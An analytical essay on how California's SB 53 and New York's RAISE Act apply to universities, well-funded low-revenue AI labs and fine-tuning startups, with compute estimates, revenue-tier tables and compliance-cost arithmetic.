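The University of California might fall outside the law because it is a public body. California courts sometimes presume that a general word like "person" leaves out government agencies, and the state's Supreme Court held in 2006 that public school districts were not "persons" who could be sued under the state's False Claims Act. The presumption is strongest where a law would interfere with the government's own powers, and a duty to publish a report arguably would not. If the university is a person, its size would not keep it outside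 the law. LAO's *Changes in University of California General Fund Spending* (2026), a table from the legislature's fiscal adviser, puts the university's spending from the state's General Fund at $4.9 billion in 2025–26. The university also receives billions from its hospitals and students.

The University of California's *2026-27 Budget for Current Operations* says that the university also oversees the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and is a partner in companies that oversee two other federal laboratories. SB 53 has an exception that might help if one of these laboratories trained a frontier model. The law does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

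SB 53 also provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would be part of the University of California if possible. These provisions take effect only once the legislature appropriates money for them. The consortium's plan is due by 1 January 2027, and the California Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* lists no filing. The legislature could still add an exemption like Empire AI's before anyone builds the cluster.

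### Can any university train a frontier model?

In 2026, universities could hardly reach 10^26 operations on their own machines. Empire AI's current supercomputer, Beta, cost $40 million, while a single run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $95 million to $294 million. Beta has 288 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Empire AI. The University of Texas's Horizon, which opened to early users in November (Yarbrough (2026), in *Horizon Opens to Early Users*), has 4,000, about 14 times as many. Governor Hochul calls Beta the country's most powerful academic research computer, and the University of Texas makes the same claim for Horizon.

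The table shows how long each machine would take to perform 10^26 operations if it did nothing else, using the speeds assumed earlier for Nvidia's B200. It also includes Gamma, Empire AI's next machine. Buffalo Rising's *Local Contractors Wanted for $74.5 Million Empire AI Project at UB* (2026) reports that Gamma's building is designed for up to 15 megawatts of computing. That would power about 7,500 Blackwell chips if each needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment.

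| Machine | Chips | With 16-bit numbers | With 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI Beta | 288 | 12.2 years | 6.1 years |
| Horizon | 4,000 | 322 days | 161 days |
| Empire AI Gamma (planned) | About 7,500 | 171 days | 86 days |

Horizon looks faster based on its published peak speed. TACC's *Horizon User Guide*, from the university's supercomputing centre, lists a peak of 20 exaflops, or 2 × 10^19 operations a second, with 16-bit numbers. At that speed the run would take 58 days, but large training runs usually achieve well under half of a chip's peak. The figure also appears to include the speedup from sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and that developers rarely use in training.

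These machines also serve many users: researchers had queued more than 300 projects for Beta when it opened in August, and the consortium is very unlikely to turn them all away for years to train one model. New York's exemption for universities therefore probably doesn't cover any model yet. A university could still cross the threshold by renting chips or, more plausibly, by working with a company that supplies them, so a joint project of that kind is the hard case most likely to arise first.

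Gamma could change this, because chips newer than Blackwell would shorten the times in the table. The University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI's permanent home* (2026) gives late summer 2028 as the expected start of Gamma's operation. Even then, giving one project half a year on the state's main academic computer would be hard to justify, especially as Anthropic has already advanced the frontier with models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

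### The campaign against the RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed already exempted universities, but the AI Alliance, a group with many university members, paid for advertisements against it. The Alliance's members include New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon and Notre Dame, as well as Meta, IBM and Intel. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), an article in The Verge, reports that the advertisements began on 23 November 2025, probably cost between $17,000 and $25,000, and may have reached more than two million people. The Alliance used them to warn that the bill would "stifle job growth" and slow a technology sector with 400,000 jobs in New York.

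In a letter to legislators on 10 June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) argued that a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot foresee or control what other people do with them. It predicted that developers would therefore stop releasing large open models in New York or forbid New York companies to use them, and that startups would have to pay for models they could otherwise get free or settle for outdated ones. The letter does not mention the exemption for universities.

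The exemption would not have addressed this worry. It protected a university that trained its own frontier model, but most academics who work with large models depend on ones that companies have released, and even a fully exempt university could have lost access to those. It is much less certain that developers would have withdrawn these models. The letter gives no example of an open model that the bill's ban on unsafe releases would have blocked. The amended Act has no such ban, so this fear now has little basis.

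There is little evidence that the universities chose to oppose the bill. Field asked nine of them, including two engineering schools, whether they knew about the campaign. Eight did not respond, and Northeastern replied but gave no comment before publication. Field describes their part in the campaign as inadvertent. The article lists partnerships between some of these universities and two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, but does not name either company as an Alliance member. A university department can join such a group to work on shared datasets without anyone in the department reading the group's letters to legislators.

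## Which well-funded newcomers fall below the revenue line?

Some startups with little or no revenue can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, though universities hardly can. The clearest example as of December 2026 is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024. It has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing. If it trains a frontier model, it will have only the basic duties under SB 53.

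The table compares SSI with nine other developers as of early December 2026. "Disclosed" means the company published the figure, "reported" means the press or a data company published it, and "estimated" means an outsider calculated it.

| Developer | Revenue in 2025 | Funding | Largest training run | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Hundreds of billions of dollars, for its parent Alphabet (disclosed) | From its parent | Not disclosed, probably above 10^26 | Large |
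| OpenAI | $13.1 billion (reported) | $110 billion in February 2026 alone (reported) | Not disclosed, probably above 10^26 | Large |
| Anthropic | At least $2.7 billion (estimated) | $30 billion in February 2026 alone (disclosed) | Most 2026 models below 10^26 (disclosed), at least one probably above | Large |
| xAI | Probably under $500 million alone (estimated), far more with affiliates | $20 billion in January 2026 (reported), then bought by SpaceX | Not disclosed, probably above 10^26 | Large |
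| SSI | None (reported) | $7 billion, plus about $5 billion from Nvidia (reported) | Unknown | Unknown, basic duties at most |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Unknown | $2 billion, with talks about $5 billion to $6 billion more (reported) | Inkling, 1.1 × 10^25 (estimated) | Probably not covered |
| Reflection AI | Unknown | Valued at $8 billion (reported) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral | About $400 million (reported, unclear basis) | At least €2 billion (reported) | Not disclosed | Unknown, probably basic duties at most |
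| Moonshot | Unknown | Alibaba and other investors | Kimi K2 (2025), about 3 × 10^24 (estimated); later models may be larger | Probably not covered |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | The hedge fund High-Flyer | DeepSeek-V3 (2024), about 3 × 10^24 (estimated); later models may be larger | Probably not covered |

The funding figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI come from PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026). Anthropic's revenue figure is a minimum, based on Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*, which shows its annualized revenue rising from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $5 billion by July. If sales never fell below those rates, Anthropic took in at least $83 million a month for seven months and $417 million a month for the other five, or about $2.7 billion for the year. The true figure is surely higher, but Anthropic's tier would be the same.

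The figure for Mistral, a French developer, comes from AIMultiple's *AI revenues*, which doesn't specify the period. If it is an annualized rate, Mistral's revenue for the calendar year was probably lower. Reflection AI's valuation is also second-hand, from Autobound, a sales-software company that cites Forbes. Autobound describes Reflection as a newcomer building open-weight models to compete with Chinese ones.

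### Estimating a training run

Outsiders can estimate the operations in a training run if the developer publishes how many tokens (words, pieces of words, or similar fragments of images or sound) the model was trained on and how many parameters it uses to process each one. Each token takes about six operations for each of those parameters: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

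Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published both numbers for its first model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens of training data. The model has 975 billion parameters in total but uses only a fraction of them for each token. The estimate is therefore:

6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) = 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

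The estimate for Inkling's original training run is about a ninth of the 10^26-operation threshold. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts, but that stage would have needed eight times as many operations as the original run to bring Inkling above the threshold, which is very unlikely for a first model. The same formula gives the figures for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers also published their parameter and token counts.

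Without those numbers, outsiders mostly have to guess. To find models above 10^25 operations, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* reviewed releases from seven companies known to have enough hardware, then searched public benchmark scores for strong models from lesser-known labs. This method works only for models that someone has released and tested, so it can't yet cover SSI. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that SSI might be about to show its first model.

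Guesses about well-known models can also be badly wrong. A commenter on backslashN's post first guessed that the original training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's disclosure, the commenter lowered the guess to roughly a quarter of that, which moved the models from above the legal threshold to below it. The table's "probably above 10^26" entries could also be wrong, although Google, OpenAI and xAI have such large computing budgets that each has very likely crossed the threshold at least once.

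SB 53 has no register of frontier developers, so a lab in the lower tier could train a frontier model and use it internally without telling California, provided it had no incident to report. New York's public list will show only the developers that consider themselves large. Private companies generally don't have to publish their revenue, and *Trends in economic inputs to AI* notes that DeepSeek is based in a country without strong reporting requirements.

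### Why funding and revenue come apart

Investors fund a company based on what they expect it to be worth later, so it can raise a lot of money while it has little revenue. A frontier lab has to pay for chips and researchers before it has a model to sell, so years can pass between its first large investment and its first large sales.

SSI raised its first $1 billion in September 2024, three months after it was founded. By July 2026 it had raised $7 billion, and Nvidia then agreed to invest a further sum that several newspapers put at $5 billion. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) that SSI still had no revenue, no plan to sell AI products soon and only 33 people listed on LinkedIn.

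At 2026 prices, $7 billion would pay for between 24 and 74 training runs of 10^26 operations if SSI spent it on nothing else. SSI should be able to find the computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google's lab and Meta's lab together use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that SSI also expects its deal with Nvidia to increase its own capacity tenfold within 12 months.

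The money Nvidia pays for SSI shares doesn't count as SSI's revenue. But the two companies also plan to work together on Nvidia's computing platforms, and a fee for that work would count. If Nvidia paid $4.4 billion for shares and $600 million for research services in one year, SSI would be over the revenue threshold the next year. If Nvidia paid the whole $5 billion for shares, SSI would have the same cash and chips but still no revenue.

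Counting interest as revenue probably wouldn't put SSI over the revenue line. Even if SSI still had all $12 billion in the bank, it would earn only $480 million a year at 4 percent.

Funding is also a poor guide to the size of a lab's training runs. Inkling's original run would have cost about $21 million at the transaction price for H100s, roughly 1 percent of the $2 billion Thinking Machines had raised. The company saved some work by building on other labs' results. 董 reports in *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型* that Inkling's design drew on DeepSeek-V3 and that its later training used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The operations Moonshot spent on Kimi don't count toward Inkling's total.

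Thinking Machines could afford much larger training runs after its next funding round. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) describes talks in September about raising $5 billion to $6 billion. In November, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) reported that the company was preparing to raise $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, but had lost a third of its team.

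Other AI startups have high revenue but no known frontier model. Perplexity (best known for its search engine), ElevenLabs (synthetic voices) and Cognition (a coding agent) have each passed $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion*. Their revenue is unusually high for startups. The Decoder's figures cover 34 companies with combined revenue of nearly $80 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89 percent of that, and the other 32 average about $275 million each.

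### Whose revenue counts?

The tier of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, depends on the affiliate rule. Voronoi, a data-visualization site, puts xAI's annualized revenue at $500 million in 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates. xAI's actual revenue for the year was probably lower because sales were growing quickly, so on its own the company would probably have started 2026 in the lower tier.

xAI bought X, Musk's social network, in March 2025. X earns money from advertising and subscriptions, and almost certainly brought the combined revenue well above $500 million. SpaceX then bought xAI in February 2026, adding the revenue of its rocket and satellite businesses. It probably doesn't matter that SpaceX didn't own xAI in 2025, since X's revenue was enough by itself. Musk also controlled all three companies that year, so they were already affiliates if "person" includes human beings.

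An independent lab with xAI's sales and the same $20 billion from investors could have stayed in the lower tier throughout 2026. The affiliate rule worked as intended for xAI only because its owner had other large businesses.

Nvidia's investment in SSI, by contrast, probably doesn't make Nvidia's revenue count toward SSI's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceX's AI business as labs that typically receive computing capacity from their parent companies. SSI will also get chips from a much larger company, but Nvidia is a minority investor. SSI was worth about $30 billion in 2025. If Nvidia invested $5 billion at that valuation, it would own 14 percent, and a higher valuation would make the share smaller. A stake of that size doesn't normally amount to control.

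The same goes for Nvidia's planned investment in Thinking Machines. Nvidia would supply half of a $5 billion to $6 billion round and get roughly 6 to 8 percent of a company valued at $40 billion. Special voting rights could change that conclusion for either lab, but outsiders can't see the contracts. New York's disclosure statement would show stakes of this size, but only labs that are already large have to file one.

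Mistral's biggest known corporate backer is ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. Altss, an investor-data company, reports that ASML co-led a €1.7 billion round in September 2025 that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. Even if ASML had bought the entire round, it would have acquired less than 15 percent of Mistral. Moonshot's position is less clear because Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36 percent of the company, though later rounds have probably reduced that share. If Alibaba had enough additional rights to control Moonshot, Alibaba's revenue would put Moonshot far above the threshold.

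DeepSeek shows how strange the rule can become. Liang Wenfeng founded both the lab and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed it, and he controls both. High-Flyer's revenue therefore probably counts as DeepSeek's, but a hedge fund's revenue depends heavily on its investment returns. Suppose a fund manages $8 billion and charges 1 percent a year plus 20 percent of its gains:

- In a year when it gains 10 percent, it earns $80 million + $160 million = $240 million.
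- In a year when it gains 30 percent, it earns $80 million + $480 million = $560 million.

A lab under common control with this fund would move between the two tiers as the fund's returns rose and fell, even if the lab's research hadn't changed. If the manager also controls the investment vehicles that hold its clients' money, the state could argue that their trading gains count as revenue too, and a 10 percent gain on $8 billion would be $800 million. A court might well reject that argument, since the gains belong mostly to clients.

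Whether DeepSeek falls below the revenue line makes no practical difference for now, unless one of its newer models took about 30 times as many operations to train as V3. California would also have trouble enforcing its law against a Chinese company with few assets in the United States.

### How SB 53 would treat a lab without revenue

Suppose a lab has finances like SSI's and starts a run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 25,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. With 16-bit numbers, the run takes about 103 days and costs $588 million at the on-demand price used earlier. The lab uses the model internally for seven months, then releases it and earns $150 million a month.

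| Date | Event | What the lab must do | What a large frontier developer would also have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | The lab raises $5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 September 2027 | Training starts | Tell safety staff their whistleblower rights, and not silence or punish them | Set up an anonymous channel for staff concerns |
| 22 October 2027 | The run passes 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents, and not mislead people about the model's catastrophic risk | Apply a published risk framework to the model |
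| December 2027 to June 2028 | Staff use the finished model internally | Nothing further | Send the state summaries of any assessments of internal-use risk |
| July 2028 | The lab releases the model | Publish the basic transparency report | Include summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| January 2029 | The lab becomes large, after earning $900 million in 2028 | Meet all the duties | The same |

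Raising $5 billion does not trigger the duties, even for a large company, because they depend on training a model. Once training starts, the lab has to notify its safety staff of their rights by posting a notice at work or writing to each of them every year. A lab with 33 employees might argue that it has nobody to notify because none of them is specifically responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents.

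SB 53 sets no deadline for a large developer to publish a framework for its first frontier model, so it is unclear exactly when the company would need one. The framework applies to the company's "frontier models", so the company could argue that it doesn't need one on 1 September, because its model won't be a frontier model for another 51 days. A cautious company would publish one before starting.

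The ban on misleading statements may matter more to a lab that raises money by promising safe AI than to most labs, because it has an incentive to overstate what it has achieved. But a general promise to build safe systems is probably too vague to be false, and SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The months of internal use are the most worrying part. The lab's staff could give the model access to the company's code and let it run experiments, much as large labs do with their own models. Unlike a large developer, the lab wouldn't have to tell the state anything about the risks. If it never intended to sell anything, it could spend years training and internally using more capable models without publishing a transparency report.

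The exception for development and evaluation would probably also let the lab share its model with some outsiders without triggering the report. The exception might cover a chipmaker that helped improve the model, but probably not one that used the model to design chips for sale.

The lab can release the model without publishing any risk assessment, and becoming a large developer in January 2029 would only partly fix this. From then on, its framework would have to cover the model, more than 14 months after the model crossed the threshold. But the lab would have to publish risk summaries only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, so it wouldn't have to add them to its July 2028 report. Its next such release might come soon, because labs update their models often.

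### Is anyone in the gap?

One view of these newcomers is that the revenue test leaves some of the most capable and secretive labs unexamined. SSI fits this description fairly well because it has enough money for dozens of frontier training runs and keeps its research confidential. It aims to build an AI more capable than people, and could work on this for years without customers. The state would learn the most about such a lab from the duties on internal use, but the revenue test exempts the lab from them.

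The other view is that the gap is empty or nearly empty, and that any lab in it would still have the basic duties. The table gives more support to the first claim, since it contains no company known both to have trained a model above 10^26 operations and to have revenue of $500 million or less. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion but released a model at about a ninth of the compute threshold. Commercially successful labs can also outgrow the lower tier quickly, as Anthropic did when its annualized revenue rose fivefold in about seven months.

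The basic duties offer limited reassurance, since they don't include risk assessments and SB 53 sets no fine for ignoring them. Labs below 10^26 operations don't have even those duties. Thinking Machines Lab delayed publishing the weights of its newest model until it had completed external safety testing (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026), which was sensible but probably voluntary. The model has 17 billion active parameters, so its original training run would have needed about 980 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, 22 times as many as Inkling was trained on.

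On balance, the companies in the table fit the second view better as of December 2026. SSI is the main exception, because it could already have crossed the compute threshold without anyone outside the company knowing. Reflection AI may be another, though there is much less evidence. The revenue test currently makes no difference for Thinking Machines, and probably none for Moonshot and DeepSeek, because their known models are too small to cross the compute threshold.

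The revenue test could matter much more in 2027. SSI should have ten times its mid-2026 computing capacity by that summer, and Thinking Machines may have another $5 billion. Either could then train a frontier model long before its revenue reached $500 million. But both might also follow Anthropic in getting more from fewer training operations, and could then build very capable models without becoming frontier developers.

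## Do the thresholds protect startups or hold back their growth?

Most AI startups have no duties under either law because they have never trained a frontier model. A typical one pays a company like OpenAI or Anthropic for access to a model and builds a product on it, such as a tool for reviewing contracts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Such a company would have no duties even with $2 billion in sales.

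### The claim about 9,000 startups

Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the original RAISE Act "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". The version that passed imposed duties only on companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. For it to cover all 9,000 startups, they would have had to spend more than $900 billion in total. The Chamber of Progress also signed R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter against an earlier version of the bill. The letter counts just over 2,000 AI startups in New York, including 35 "unicorns" that had raised about $17 billion.

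Zvi replied that "exactly zero of these 9,000 startups would have to lift a single finger", and called the claim bad faith. He was right about the definitions and probably about the number in 2025, but that number might have risen later. Reflection AI, which is based in New York and valued at $8 billion, could plausibly spend $100 million on training.

Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) argues that the cost of recording safety tests might push smaller startups and research organizations out of the market. But only large developers had to keep those records, so a startup would have needed to spend $100 million on training before it faced the cost.

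The laws could still affect ordinary startups indirectly, by making the models they depend on scarcer or more expensive. The AI Alliance's fear that developers would withdraw open models has little basis now that New York has dropped its ban on unsafe releases. Any price increase would probably be too small to matter. OpenAI has annualized revenue of about $50 billion, so if compliance cost it $5 million a year and it passed all of that on to customers, its prices would rise by about 0.01 percent. A startup that spends $1 million a year on OpenAI's models would pay about $100 more.

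The startup lobby softened its position after Hochul's amendments to the RAISE Act. In American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, executive director Vanessa Day welcomed the amendments for recognizing the needs of "Little Tech" but objected to a growing patchwork of state laws.

### Does the original developer's compute count?

The laws are less clear about a company that further trains someone else's model. The compute clause may include the original training run, but the definition of a frontier developer seems to cover only the computing power that the company itself has used.

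Suppose a startup downloads an open model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, then fine-tunes it with another 10^22, at a cost of about $19,000. If the original training run counts toward the startup's total, the startup is a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. A bank with $50 billion in revenue that did the same would be a large frontier developer and need a risk framework. If only a company's own computing counts, neither company has any duties.

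Neil Chilson takes the second view in *More on SB 53*, writing that companies that fine-tune another developer's model have no obligations. A reader quoted the compute clause in response and asked why the original run would not count. Law firms' summaries don't settle the question. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) counts both the original run and later modifications toward the total but doesn't specify whose they are, and Morrison Foerster does the same for New York. Davis Wright Tremaine advises each organization to check whether "its current training" exceeds the threshold, which fits Chilson's view better.

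Chilson's reading is probably correct. Someone who fine-tunes a frontier model has arguably "trained" one, so the separate condition about the computing power that person used would add little if it counted computing power used by others. A reader could object that the condition refers back to the technical specifications of a frontier model, which include the original run. But a startup that downloads a model's weights has not used the computing power that produced them.

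The history of the bills also gives some support to Chilson's reading. The vetoed SB 1047 had a separate fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million, and SB 53 has none. A court could infer that the legislature chose not to cover companies that fine-tune, although the legislature may have thought the compute clause already covered them. The practical consequences of the broader reading matter more. Thousands of ordinary businesses could become frontier developers by spending a few thousand dollars, which is hard to reconcile with a law meant for companies at the frontier.

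Chilson's reading leaves a gap, because the original developer may not be responsible for the modified model either. Several business groups wanted SB 53 to make clear that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified, according to the Assembly's September 2025 floor analysis. Chilson wanted a similar clarification. The enacted text already supports that limit, since it requires a transparency report when a frontier developer itself deploys a new or substantially modified model. If a company with $3 billion in revenue added 5 × 10^25 operations of biology training to an open model trained with 1.5 × 10^26, perhaps no one would have to report on the result.

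A company deciding whether to fine-tune a large open model currently cannot be certain how the definitions apply to it. The states could resolve this without a lawsuit. New York's regulator can probably do it by rule, and California's Department of Technology can recommend a clearer definition. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited comments on all three size-related definitions until 1 June 2026.

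### How close has a real company come?

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has done far more than light fine-tuning. It built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*. Cursor's own further training took 85 percent of the computing budget, as The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports. If the other 15 percent was Moonshot's original training, a rough estimate is possible:

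- Suppose Kimi K2.5 took 6 × 10^24 operations, twice the estimate for the earlier Kimi K2.
- The total for Composer 2.5 would be 6 × 10^24 ÷ 0.15 = 4 × 10^25 operations.
- Cursor's own share would be 85 percent of that, or 3.4 × 10^25.

Both figures are below 10^26, so Composer 2.5 probably isn't a frontier model under either reading. The dispute matters much less for a company like Cursor, which did most of the training itself, than for one that lightly fine-tunes a model already above the threshold.

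Cursor is also training a larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI business, using ten times as much computing power. On the same assumptions, that would be about 4 × 10^26 operations, which is well above the threshold, and the total would include no other developer's training.

### What does compliance cost?

The legislature's fiscal analyses of SB 53 estimate the law's cost to the state but not to companies. In August 2025, the Assembly Appropriations Committee reported that the Justice Department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff. Under that version of the bill, the department would have received the incident reports. The September version gave that job to the Office of Emergency Services, at a cost the floor analysis estimates in the low millions of dollars a year.

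If the state can handle every developer's reports for a few million dollars a year, one developer's paperwork probably doesn't cost much more than that. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities could cost more than reporting the results, but SB 53 largely lets developers choose which tests to run.

Anthropic told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that the company and many other frontier developers already followed. For those companies, the added work is mainly reporting to the state. Anthropic supported the bill, so it had some reason to make compliance sound easy. The business groups opposing the bill had the opposite incentive, but in the parts of their letter that the floor analysis reprints, they object to fines, deadlines and the risk of leaks without estimating what compliance would cost.

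The table compares three possible yearly costs with the $190 million training run used as an example earlier.

| Yearly cost | Basis | Share of a $190 million run | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | The Justice Department's estimate for its own staff | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| $5 million | Ten specialists at $500,000 each | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| $20 million | A deliberately high guess | 10.5% | 4.0% |

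New York's fee on large developers would add somewhat to these costs, and lawsuits could add more. Chilson points out that SB 53's anonymous reporting channel comes with quarterly briefings for a company's leadership, and thinks the records would be a "discovery goldmine" for lawyers suing the company. One large shareholder lawsuit could cost more than employing safety staff for several years. This risk is real but hard to estimate, and a company that ignored its employees' warnings might face such a lawsuit anyway.

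A very small lab may find it harder to staff compliance work than to pay for it. If SSI hired ten compliance specialists, its listed staff of 33 would grow by almost a third. This staffing burden is probably the best argument that the revenue test protects new labs, since the test saves them little money.

### What happens at other size thresholds?

Economists have found that companies sometimes stay small to avoid regulation. The best-known example is in France, where many labour rules take effect once a company has 50 employees. It then has to set up a works council, for instance, and follow stricter procedures for mass layoffs.

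Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) studied this threshold in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but France had too many firms just below 50 employees and too few just above. They compared this pattern with a model of how large each firm would have grown without the rules. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour and cost the economy 3.4 percent of GDP, or 0.9 percent if wages could have fallen freely to absorb the cost. Workers lost the most, and small firms gained.

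Some firms below the French threshold may have been larger than they reported. Askenazy, Breda, Moreau and Pecheu (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, found that under-reporting explained much of the cluster. Chilson cites the French threshold as a warning about SB 53, but this later finding suggests that companies may more readily under-report their size than change their growth plans.

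*Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, a 2024 study of US public companies by Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu, is closer to SB 53 because it deals with disclosure rules and a financial threshold. Many of these rules apply once a company's public float, the value of its shares held by outside investors, exceeds a set amount such as $75 million. The researchers found unusually many companies just below thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012, and used the size of these clusters to estimate how much companies would give up to avoid the rules. They estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median public company 4.1 percent of its market value. These costs explained only a small part of the long decline in the number of US public companies.

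So a threshold for disclosure duties can change what companies do. The size of the effect depends on what the duties cost, how easily companies can adjust the number being measured, and how long they expect to stay near the threshold.

### Would a lab hold its revenue under $500 million?

A lab would have to give up profitable sales to stay under the threshold. Suppose the extra duties cost $5 million a year and the lab keeps 50 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct costs of serving customers. If its revenue would otherwise be $505 million, staying at $500 million loses it $2.5 million in profit and saves the $5 million cost of the duties. If its revenue would otherwise be $520 million, it loses $10 million in profit to save the same $5 million.

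The table shows the revenue above which holding back stops being worthwhile.

| Yearly cost of the extra duties | Lab keeps 20 percent of each sale | Lab keeps 50 percent of each sale |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $510 million | $504 million |
| $5 million | $525 million | $510 million |
| $20 million | $600 million | $540 million |

Few AI companies are likely to stay in these ranges for long. A lab whose revenue was about to double from $400 million to $800 million would have to turn away $300 million in sales to stay within the $500 million threshold. At a 50 percent margin, it would lose $150 million in profit to avoid a $5 million cost. If investors valued it at 20 times its revenue, losing even $10 million in sales would also reduce its value by $200 million.

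Many French companies with 49 employees, by contrast, grow slowly and may have no plans to reach 100. A mature AI company with flat revenue could eventually behave like them. For now, a lab near the line would more likely adjust the timing of its sales or its accounting than limit its growth. For example, it could move a $10 million sale from December to January or record only its own share of partner sales. That would delay the heavier duties by a year without changing the size of the business.

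It is too early to tell from the data whether developers are limiting their revenue to stay below the $500 million threshold. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so 2026 is the first full year in which they could have done so, and the accounts for that year aren't finished. Of the developers compared earlier, Mistral seems to be the closest below the threshold, but its investors presumably expect its revenue to grow well past that level.

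Staying below the threshold would also save less work for a lab that sells in Europe. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and their developers must assess and reduce that risk regardless of revenue. A lab that already does this work for European regulators could reuse much of it in California.

### Licensing a model instead of training one

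Chilson expects most large companies outside the AI industry to license a frontier model and customize it. He argues that SB 53 slightly discourages them from building their own, because an established bank or retailer would be a large frontier developer from its first day of training. He is right, but the effect should be small. Compliance costs of $5 million are unlikely to deter a bank from a $190 million training run, and Chilson concedes that licensing would usually be cheaper even without the law.

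Cursor's use of Kimi is an example of licensing since January 2026, but there is no sign that SB 53 was the reason. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* suggests that Cursor could not build its own frontier model, while OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on theirs. Cursor did not disclose that Composer 2, its previous model, was built on Kimi until Moonshot employees discovered it. A co-founder later called the omission a mistake. Even if SB 53 had covered Composer 2, Cursor would not have had to name the base model in the basic transparency report.

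Chilson also warns that large companies could outsource regulated work to small ones. A drug company with $40 billion in revenue might pay an independent lab to train a frontier model. If the drug company did not control the lab, the $40 billion would not count toward the lab's revenue, and the lab could stay in the lower tier. But the fees would count. A lab with $100 million in other sales could take two such contracts at $190 million each and stay in the lower tier with $480 million, but a third in the same year would bring it to $670 million and move it out of that tier. New York could also argue that the lab and its customer were acting in concert and so formed a single "person". Outsourcing might therefore work once or twice for a small lab, but it would be a poor long-term strategy.

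### Selling the company

Under the affiliate rule, a lab that trains a frontier model usually moves into the upper tier when a large company buys it. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX on 14 August 2026 in a deal that valued it at $60 billion, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026). If Anysphere is a developer of the larger model it is training with SpaceX, it will probably be a large frontier developer regardless of its own revenue.

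The thresholds probably had nothing to do with Cursor's sale to SpaceX. Cursor (2026) announced that joining SpaceX would give it access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" and let it build stronger models at lower cost. Compliance costs of $5 million a year would be less than 0.01 percent of the purchase price. SpaceX's AI business had probably trained a frontier model, in which case it already had the same duties.

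The affiliate rule could matter more to a buyer with no other AI business. Such a buyer could take a minority stake in the lab and license its models. The buyer's revenue would then not be counted with the lab's, as long as the buyer did not gain control. Companies already make deals like this for other reasons, including competition law, so it would be hard to tell whether SB 53 had influenced one.

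### Publishing a framework voluntarily

A lab with revenue below $500 million can still publish a risk framework voluntarily, as the largest developers did before either law existed. It has some reason to do so, since a framework may reassure business customers and would give the lab a head start on compliance before its revenue crosses the threshold.

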